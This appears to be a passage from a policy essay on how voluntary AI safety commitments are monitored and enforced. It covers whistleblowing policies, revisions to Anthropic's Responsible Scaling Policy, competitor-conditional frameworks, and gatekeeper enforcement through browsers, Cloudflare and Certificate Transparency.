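Employees see what happens between inspections. Suppose each employee who knows of a breach has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%, and if five know, it is about 10%. The chances are not really independent, since people who watch a colleague suffer for speaking up will be less willing to do so themselves, but the number of witnesses still matters. Good security can reduce that number. The White House commitments ask companies to limit access to model weights to employees who need it, which leaves fewer people able to notice a lapse.

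The Future of Life Institute rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while no other company averaged more than 1.0. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published such a policy, while Google and Meta described theirs in the survey. A zero may again mean that a company disclosed nothing, because the institute gave no points where it found no information.

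All four of these companies explicitly protect employees who report that the company has violated its own safety framework. This matters a great deal for voluntary promises, since it gives staff some protection for reporting a breach that may not be illegal. What happens after the report is less reassuring:

- Anthropic's policy is the only one of the four that earned points for letting investigators and an anonymous employee write back and forth.
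- OpenAI's is the only one that earned points for confirming receipt within a week.
- Google's is the only one that earned any points for letting an employee appeal the outcome.
- None of the four earned a point for checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

An internal report also goes to the company that may have broken the promise, so other companies and the public may never hear of it. All four companies tell staff about outside channels, but only Google received full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is urgent. OpenAI received half marks, and Anthropic and Meta received none.

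Two state laws, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, add some protection. They prohibit retaliation against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. They also require an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to whoever made the report. These provisions do not cover a broken promise that creates no such danger and violates neither law.

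An employee deciding whether to report a breach has to guess how the company will respond, and will consider how it has treated its critics as well as its written policy. Meta's policy scores reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about working there. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and each breach can cost her $50,000. In 2024, OpenAI employees fought publicly over clauses that could strip departing staff of their equity. Complaints are not always justified. For example, a British tribunal dismissed one of the retaliation claims that the index lists against Google.

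### Who could notice a breach

The main AI safety promises differ in who could discover that a company had broken them. A single commitment often belongs in more than one row of the table because outsiders can see only part of what it covers.

| Who could notice a breach | Promises | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Publish a model's capabilities and limits; publish a safety framework; reward outsiders who report flaws; mark AI-generated content | Whether the published statements are true and complete |
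| An auditor or tester with access | Test a model thoroughly before release; restrict access to its weights; monitor models used inside the company | Anything the company does not show them, or changes after they leave |
| Employees | Give safety teams real authority; follow the safety framework when deciding on a release; share known risks with governments | Decisions outside their own team |
| Possibly nobody until harm occurs | Keep weights out of thieves' hands; keep a model's risks below the level the company has called intolerable | A theft that leaves no trace; a dangerous ability that the tests did not find |

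Different parts of a promise to test models before release can belong in different rows. The public can see whether a company has published a test report. A tester with access to the model can repeat some of the tests and may find that the report understated a danger. But if managers decided to release the model before the tests were finished, probably only employees would know.

Outsiders without special access can test some conduct, much as California has tested whether websites honor privacy signals. Anyone can ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions, for example, and see whether it refuses. But they cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its models finished only after a period of broad internal use, so any breach during that period would have been visible mainly to staff.

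In the last row, the company itself may not know it has broken its promise. A penalty for the outcome would then come too late to prevent the harm and would do little to deter it beforehand. It would be more practical for the company to promise specific precautions that an auditor can inspect in advance, such as limits on who can copy the weights. This promises less than the original, since a company can take every listed precaution and still lose its weights.

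Openly rewriting a promise belongs in the first row because anyone who has kept the old version can compare it with the new one, even if outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed either version.

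## Safety frameworks when rivals move ahead

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. It keeps the old versions online, so anyone can check what the company promised and when it dropped a promise. That makes the policy a good test of the fifth condition, that leaving or rewriting a rule must have serious consequences, since otherwise a company can always rewrite a promise instead of breaking it.

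### From threshold to safeguard

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A framework may also set out what the company must do if those safeguards aren't ready.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Models that may have this ability get Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers (separate models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content), controls on who may use the model without those classifiers, and stronger security around the weights. Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025.

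The versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026 also had a rule for missing safeguards. Anthropic could first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had none, it was supposed to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable as that one until the required security was in place.

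Safety frameworks depend on knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold, which has become harder to establish. In its explanation of version 3, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

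Changing the policy is much easier than testing a model against it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. Anthropic must publish the new text and a list of the changes by the day it takes effect. Nobody outside the company has to agree, and there is no waiting period for staff or the public to object. In the model's terms, the formal part of e, the cost of exit, is a single board decision. The rest is any loss of reputation and of employees' trust.

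### Nine versions

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Sets out safety levels and a duty to pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaces prescribed tests with a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold; allows six months between full rounds of testing instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs; drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
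| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Replaces the general duty to stop with narrower ones; adds public roadmaps and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
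| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the automated research threshold again; lets Anthropic show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of these revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 gave the Trust a new power, and the risk reports introduced in version 3.0 contain much more than Anthropic had previously promised to publish.

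The revision of May 2025 is more awkward. Eight days after it took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3. The old text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the insiders Anthropic had to guard against, while the new text excluded any sophisticated insider. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That may be right, but the company narrowed a security requirement just before it had to meet it, and it needed nobody else's permission to do so.

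Marked-up comparisons make small changes like this easy to find. As of May 2026, Anthropic offered one for version 2.2 and for each revision after version 3.0, but none for version 3.0 itself, which it called a comprehensive rewrite.

### What version 3 changed about stopping

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures are in place that keep the risks acceptable. Since version 3, Anthropic has divided its safeguards into those it plans to adopt regardless of what others do and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the second set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

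Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, which it describes in an appendix about competitors. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
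- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Outside these situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety but has not promised to. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve.

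Anthropic kept some of its commitments to stop, but stopping is now optional in the case the old rule was written for, where safeguards are missing and rivals are close behind.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot control the total risk. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It adds that unclear test results were weak grounds for collective action, that the US federal government had become less interested in safety rules, and that a single company might be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards. For example, the research organization RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

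The last reason explains why Anthropic expected the rule to become hard to follow, but it doesn't show that the rule was wrong. A promise to stop when safeguards are unavailable matters most when the safeguards are very hard to build. The case against the rule therefore depends mainly on the claim that the world would be less safe if Anthropic stopped alone. Whether that is true depends on how quickly rivals would catch up and how much good Anthropic does by staying ahead, both of which are hard to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

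The old commitment was also less absolute than Anthropic now suggests. In 2023 the company allowed for loosening it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe. A footnote added in 2024 went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Version 3 made this exception the normal case.

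Anthropic reports that it met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. It kept that part of the policy and rewrote the part it expected to cost too much, as the first and fifth conditions together predict. The timing is defensible, because a company that expects to break a promise does better to admit it early. Anthropic also rejected the option of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that any company could meet them, which it considered contrary to the spirit of the policy.

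The rewrite fits poorly with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below an intolerable level. But each company defines "intolerable" for itself, and could define it relative to dangers that other models already pose.

### The threshold for automated research

The remaining duties to delay depend on a threshold that has changed twice since February 2026. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

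"Dramatically" means a doubling of the pace. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall (3 × 3). At double the pace, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a large part of the speedup, and further acceleration must seem likely.

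In July, Anthropic settled a dispute about the threshold by stating that steady or slowing overall progress does not cross it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. It also concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of July 15, one week after that revision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. In the example above, that would be an improvement of about 76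 instead of 81. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

On November 10, Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report published with the model) that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision and points out that outsiders cannot see enough of the forecasts behind it to judge it.

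If Anthropic had revised the definition in July just to avoid the threshold, it would have had little reason to declare the threshold met four months later. But a company that writes the threshold, measures it and can revise it has a lot of discretion over when it applies.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company's own plan at this level consists of ambitious security projects, detailed records of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behavior and outside review of its reports. The duties to delay apply only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor is close or that all competitors are safe. Both are hard to establish when there are several strong companies, some of them secretive.

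### What other companies wrote about their rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also makes the company's requirements depend on rivals. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. If another company releases a model with such a capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other company and share information to support its claim that it is.

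That last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the most careless company, but it still allows OpenAI to be only slightly more careful. If a second company had the same clause, it could then lower its safeguards too, and a third could follow, with each truthfully describing itself as more careful than some other company.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. It warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This position is close to Anthropic's argument for version 3, and it is vaguer than OpenAI's clause because it includes no test for deciding when others have done too little.

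Meta's framework of the same month also depends on rivals' actions, but less explicitly. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios if the company could not reduce the risk. A model does not uniquely enable something that a rival's model already makes possible, so a rival's reckless release could move a Meta model below the threshold even if Meta's framework stayed the same.

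xAI set numerical limits on its models' behavior in the framework it published in August 2025. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in xAI's tests and lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A rival's release does not change either number. But a model that lies 49% of the time would pass, so a fixed limit is not necessarily a demanding one.

### Late reports, missing reports and new readings

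The companies that signed at Seoul had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. In March, METR listed published frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories, including an unfinished draft from xAI. Mistral AI, IBM, Inflection, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI were not on the list.

Late publication, reinterpretation and amendment can all have the same result as a plain breach, but they affect a rule differently. A company that publishes a report late still accepts that it owes the report. A company that decides the rule never covered the case also weakens the rule for later cases. If it amends the rule openly, at least everyone can see that the promise has changed.

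| Case | What happened | The company's explanation | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's framework | Draft in February 2025; xAI missed its own May deadline and published the final version in August | No public reason at the time | Delay |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Available to the public in March 2025; first model card about three weeks later | The release was experimental, and a card would follow at general availability | Delay, defended by a narrow reading of "release" |
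| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Released in April 2025 without a system card | It was not a frontier model | Reinterpretation |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Released in July 2025; model card in August | A safety adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities | Delay |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Released in February 2026 without safeguards that a watchdog group said the framework required | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were needed only if a model could also act on its own for long periods | Disputed: breach or reinterpretation |
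| Anthropic's 2024 tests | One round finished three days late | The extra time improved the tests | Delay, then amendment |

Competition gives companies a motive to publish reports late, because a report takes staff time and the launch date matters commercially. But none of these cases proves that a company put speed first. Google and OpenAI could point to real ambiguity, because the White House commitments called for reports on "significant" new models, and neither "significant" nor "frontier" has a fixed boundary. The second condition, a defined duty, was therefore not met.

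In October 2024, Anthropic reported a three-day delay in testing, along with other shortfalls. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. One set was not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required, and the company had replaced some of the prescribed autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases it also changed the rule it had not met, for example by extending the testing interval from three months to six. It gave a sensible reason, that the shorter interval had forced teams to favor frequent tests over better ones, but an outside regulator would not normally let a company double a deadline it had missed.

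A more serious case came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered these chats for eleven months. This may have broken Anthropic's policy, which since 2024 had let it rely on access controls and monitoring instead of the usual filters for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users. If the contractors did not qualify, or nobody monitored them properly, Anthropic breached the central ASL-3 protection.

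Under version 3, Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards it describes in a risk report or report noteworthy deviations. It reported this one and, according to Constantin, downgraded the verdict it had given in February. The reporting duty let outsiders learn of a failure they could not have found themselves, but it did not prevent the failure or impose a penalty for it.

### Restraint that no framework required

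In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to a limited group of organizations so that they could repair important software first. It stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

The company gave up sales by waiting, though the amount is hard to estimate. Some of the selected organizations paid for access, the publicity was valuable, and a company short of computing power might not have been able to serve everyone anyway. Even so, releasing its strongest model widely would have been the obvious commercial choice, so its decision to wait is evidence that companies don't always give in to competitive pressure.

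OpenAI has also accepted delays. In July 2025 it postponed its first openly downloadable language model in years, saying it needed more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. It released the model in August. The delay was short, but demand for the model was strong and Chinese competitors were already releasing theirs.

Anthropic's largest public act of restraint came on November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the delay applies to pre-training, the first and longest stage, and lasts until at least January. Anthropic also paused the general release of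 new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Amodei said publicly that no particular incident had prompted the decision. The policy does not seem to have required it either, since clear evidence about competitors would trigger a duty to delay and there was no sign of such evidence. The decision fits the freedom to pause that Anthropic had spelled out in version 3.1.

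*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped after the announcement. Investors may not have been rewarding caution, since share prices move for many reasons and some investors may have taken the pause as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. But if customers and shareholders do reward caution, T − R is smaller than it looks, and a company gives up little by holding back. The pause would then be weaker evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss for safety and better evidence that restraint need not cause one.

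The pause also covers only general release, so Anthropic can still use new models internally or give them to selected customers. The company expects the risks of automated research to appear in internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic hopes to formalize its new voluntary steps over time. Two days later, Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current. The company can therefore end the pause without amending its policy.

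In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, publicly criticized Anthropic's record on making sacrifices for its mission, and Amodei replied. In the November essay, Amodei maintained that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, who had covered the exchange with Calvin, discusses the record in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases outside pressure forced it to act in ways that were not obvious.

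If a government or a shortage of computing power forced a company's decision, we learn little from it about whether the company would keep a promise under competitive pressure. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview is better evidence than most, because the company made it without a written duty and while rivals were developing similar models. But in the same year, Anthropic also chose to weaken its duty to stop. The company showed more restraint with Mythos than an outsider would have predicted from the policy alone, though someone who watched only its releases might have missed how much of the duty it had removed.

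Amodei offers recruiting as one reason restraint can benefit a company. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the model, this raises the payoff from complying without any rival having to punish anyone. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about how much it matters. The mechanism should work best for practices that are visible and fairly easy to copy. A competitor can adopt a whistleblowing policy to attract an engineer much more easily than it can give up six weeks of model training.

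Anthropic has also met public goals that it does not treat as binding. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of outside bug hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself and had been moderately confident of reaching the goal, so this is little evidence of how it would handle goals that required it to fall behind rivals.

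### Is a conditional pledge weaker?

An unconditional pledge can give rivals an incentive to break the rule, even though it sounds stronger than a conditional one. Take the earlier payoffs, in which a company earns 5 by breaking the rule alone, 3 if both comply and 1 if both break it. If company A will comply no matter what, company B earns 5 by breaking the rule and 3 by complying, so it breaks the rule. If A will comply only as long as B does, and can respond quickly, B soon earns 1 instead of 3 after breaking the rule, so it has a reason to comply.

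A conditional pledge may also be more believable, because a company that loses heavily by complying alone has a strong motive to abandon an unconditional one, and everyone can see that in advance. Anthropic's rewrite of its pledge supports this. The older pledge was in that sense weaker than it looked, although it led Anthropic to build better safeguards and, by the company's account, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks.

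The advantage depends on what a company does when it cannot tell whether its rivals are complying. OpenAI keeps its full requirements unless it can confirm that another company has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's second duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all relevant competitors are safe.

Suppose there are four competitors, and each independently has a 50% chance of being demonstrably safe, a 10% chance of being demonstrably unsafe and a 40% chance of being impossible to judge. The probability that all four are demonstrably safe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so a duty that starts only when every competitor is proven safe would rarely apply. The probability that none is demonstrably unsafe is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so a duty that ends only when a competitor is proven unsafe would apply about ten times as often. Yet companies could describe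 either pledge as conditional on what others do.

The numbers are invented, and the two duties also differ in other ways. OpenAI's duty concerns the safeguards a model needs, while Anthropic's concerns delaying highly capable models, and Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. But secrecy clearly matters more to a pledge whose default is noncompliance. Two companies that would both gladly slow down could each continue only because neither could see enough of the other's work to be sure the other would slow down too.

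Anthropic's other duty, to delay while it has a clear lead, avoids part of this problem because it does not require rivals to be safe. The company must use its lead to work on safety, and the duty ends when the lead is gone. Delay does the least harm to its competitive position when no rival is close, so this promise should be relatively easy to keep, but it offers no protection in a close race.

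A conditional pledge can therefore be more credible than an unconditional one, but only if companies can verify one another's conduct and each stays bound until someone proves that another has broken its pledge. The company that wrote the pledge must also be unable to change the conditions easily. Some governments now require companies to follow the frameworks they publish, but this discourages them from breaking a framework more than from rewriting it. Anthropic concludes that the best way to apply its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

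## Enforcement by companies that control access

The third parties in Anthropic's proposal could be governments, but private companies already enforce rules on the web that have no legal force. A gatekeeper is a private company that controls access others need and can refuse it to those who break a rule.

### How a gatekeeper changes the calculation

A gatekeeper can make a breach harder, which lowers T, the payoff from defecting. It can also withdraw access from anyone it catches, which works like the fine in the earlier model.

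Suppose a company values everything its crawler collects in a year at 100, spread evenly across the web, and could gain 0.01 by taking one site's pages against the owner's wishes. If the owner catches the crawler and blocks it, the company loses only pages it was not supposed to have. But a network that handles traffic for a fifth of the web could block the crawler from pages worth 20. Even if the network catches only one breach in a thousand, the expected loss is 0.02, twice the gain.

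To enforce a rule, a gatekeeper must control something that others depend on and cannot easily get elsewhere. It also needs a way to tell who is breaking the rule, unless it can take the same tool away from everyone. Since no law requires it to act, it needs its own reason to do so, such as pleasing customers or protecting its business.

The rule-breaker cannot waive the penalty, so a rule enforced this way is binding. The gatekeeper can waive it, however, and sometimes does.

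### Browsers and tracking cookies

Do Not Track left websites to decide whether to honor it. A browser maker, however, controls what the browser stores and sends, so it can block third-party cookies, which advertising companies use to recognize the same browser on many sites.

Apple began adding restrictions of this kind to Safari in 2017. When it dropped Do Not Track in 2019, *Intelligent Tracking Prevention 2.1*, a post from WebKit, the project that builds Safari's engine, noted that the signal had no technical enforcement. Safari's own protections were on by default. Mozilla's *Today’s Firefox Blocks Third-Party Tracking Cookies and Cryptomining by Default* announced in September 2019 that Firefox was starting to block cookies from known trackers for all users. In 2020, Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default, according to WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and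 More*.

Firefox relied on a list of trackers from the company Disconnect, so trackers missing from the list could keep operating. Safari needed no list because it treated all companies alike, but Apple had to build a separate way for embedded services to request access to their cookies. Neither browser maker had to know what an advertising company did with data on its own servers, or agree with advertisers on what "tracking" meant.

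Trackers soon found ways around the blocks. Mozilla's *Latest Firefox rolls out Enhanced Tracking Protection 2.0* reports that Firefox had blocked 3.4 trillion tracking cookies since turning the feature on, but that some trackers had begun to send people briefly through their own sites on the way to the page they wanted, so that their cookies were no longer third-party cookies. Mozilla responded by regularly deleting such cookies. The 3.4 trillion figure counts failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how many people escaped tracking.

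Google, which makes the most widely used browser, had much less reason to block cookies because it earns most of its money from advertising. It planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and replace them with its own technologies. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worried that this could favor Google's advertising business over its rivals, and in 2022 it accepted legal commitments from Google about how the change would work. Google later abandoned the plan. In April 2025 it also dropped a proposal to ask users whether to allow the cookies, according to the timeline in the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, and the CMA released it from the commitments that October. Regulatory pressure and objections from advertisers make it hard to say how much Google's own interest mattered. Still, most web users never got the default protection that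 Safari users had.

### Stricter requests to crawlers

Headlines often use the word "block" for two different ways that news publishers have recently restricted AI crawlers. Some publishers have written a stricter robots.txt file, which is still only a request. Others refuse to send their pages to the crawlers.

Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, chose the stricter request in May 2026. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that its consumer news sites now disallow every bot except those they name. The *Journal* makes more than 60 exceptions, including search crawlers and three OpenAI bots. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with News Corp, Dow Jones's parent company.

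Unlike a blocklist, an allowlist of this kind covers bots that the publisher has never heard of. Such allowlists are still rare. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publisher sites disallow all bots by default, according to figures Deck cites from Known Agents, a company that tracks bots. But 79% of top news publishers restrict at least one AI training bot, according to an analysis cited in Search Engine Journal's *More news sites default to blocking AI crawlers*.

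Reuters made a similar change to its robots.txt file. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* quotes Alphonse Hardel, who runs Reuters' licensing business, as calling the file "non-binding" but useful for telling AI companies that they need to talk to Reuters first. Reuters can also identify unauthorized scraping by checking bots against its public list of approved ones.

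### Refusing the page

People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, blocks all bots it has not approved. When it switched from a blocklist to an allowlist at the start of 2026, the number of bot names it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. The switch also broke its email newsletters for about five minutes, because the company had forgotten that the mailing services send bots to check links. Smaller newsrooms, including Bay City News in California, have made the same move (Nakashima, 2026, *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*).

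Many sites rely on a content delivery network to refuse crawlers' requests. This is a company that receives visitors' requests and either answers them itself or passes them on to the site. Cloudflare, the best-known example, released Robotcop in December 2024, a tool that lets site owners turn the rules in robots.txt into firewall rules. If the file disallows GPTBot, Cloudflare sends GPTBot an error instead of the page.

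In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it was the first company of its kind to block AI crawlers by default, though each new customer would choose whether to allow them (Cloudflare, 2025). More than a million customers had already turned on its one-click block.

This kind of enforcement depends on identifying who operates each crawler. Operators can publish their crawlers' internet addresses, or sign each request with a secret key so that Cloudflare can check the signature against a public one. A dishonest operator will do neither, but Cloudflare's basic protection blocks unverified bots. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) promises to withdraw "Verified" status from bots that abuse the preferences sites state about reusing their content. It describes losing trusted status across more than 20% of web domains as "a deterrent with teeth". Perplexity lost its verified status in 2025,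 after the dispute over its undeclared crawlers.

### Why Cloudflare let Googlebot through

Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from September 15 it would block these crawlers on any site that had chosen to block training, which would have removed the site from Google's search results.

Cloudflare dropped that plan before the date arrived. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes the replacement, a setting called Disallow AI Training. The setting blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It lets in the three mixed crawlers and writes a preference against training into robots.txt. Site owners can still block the mixed crawlers too, but they would lose their search traffic.

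Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents this as a model shared with the three companies, whose crawlers it labels "Accountable". PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) lists the conditions that Cloudflare had set in August for a mixed crawler to keep its access. The operator must

- respect a preference against training in robots.txt;
- give site owners a way to opt out of AI summaries;
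- show owners which of their pages it made available for training, along with data on search results;
- be able to demonstrate publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

These conditions are much stronger than anything in robots.txt, but Cloudflare seems to have applied them leniently. PPC Land noted in August that no major operator offered the page-by-page reporting. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honored training opt-outs when the new setting started in September, while Bing's support for the robots.txt preference was still pending. Bingbot therefore got the benefit of the label before Microsoft could fully meet the first condition.

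Cloudflare had little choice if it wanted to keep its customers happy. According to Rijo, 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and fewer than 1% block search. A site that disappears from Google loses readers immediately, while Google can do without almost any single site. Cloudflare might have put real pressure on Google if most of its customers had accepted the loss of readers together, but each would have gained by exempting Googlebot.

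Cloudflare blocks the training crawlers of Anthropic and OpenAI, which run them separately from their other crawlers. It asks Google, Apple and Microsoft not to use pages for training, but can't check whether they comply.

### Certificate Transparency

Browser makers had more success with the companies that issue security certificates. These companies, called certificate authorities, vouch that a website's encryption key belongs to its domain, and the site presents the certificate when a browser connects. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, any of which can technically issue one for any domain. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created a false certificate for google.com, which attackers used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. No rule required authorities to tell domain owners, such as Google, about certificates issued for their domains.

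Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. It works in four steps:

1. The authority submits a certificate to several logs before a site uses it.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry.
3. The website sends these timestamps to the browser along with the certificate.
4. The browser checks the signatures and, if there are too few valid ones, shows a warning instead of the page.

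Anyone can search the logs, so a domain's owner can look for certificates they never ordered. A log's operator can't secretly delete an entry. The operator regularly publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of all the entries, and deleting or changing an old entry would produce a fingerprint that doesn't match the one observers have saved.

Chrome began to require logging for all newly issued certificates at the end of April 2018, and Apple followed that October. Firefox added the requirement on desktop computers in 2025. No law required certificate authorities to log their certificates, but website owners buy certificates so that browsers will accept them. An authority whose certificates set off a warning in Chrome would lose its customers to competitors almost immediately.

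The rule meets all five of the earlier conditions. Submitting a certificate is automatic and takes little effort. The duty is precise enough for software to check, and browsers check it on ordinary connections, so a missing timestamp rarely goes unnoticed for long. The penalty follows without an investigation. A certificate authority can hardly leave the system, because it cannot choose which browsers its customers' visitors use. Google also had its own reason to insist on the logs, because attackers had impersonated its services.

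Internet Explorer could not compare a site's P3P codes with what the site did. Certificate Transparency requires a certificate authority to publish the actual certificate.

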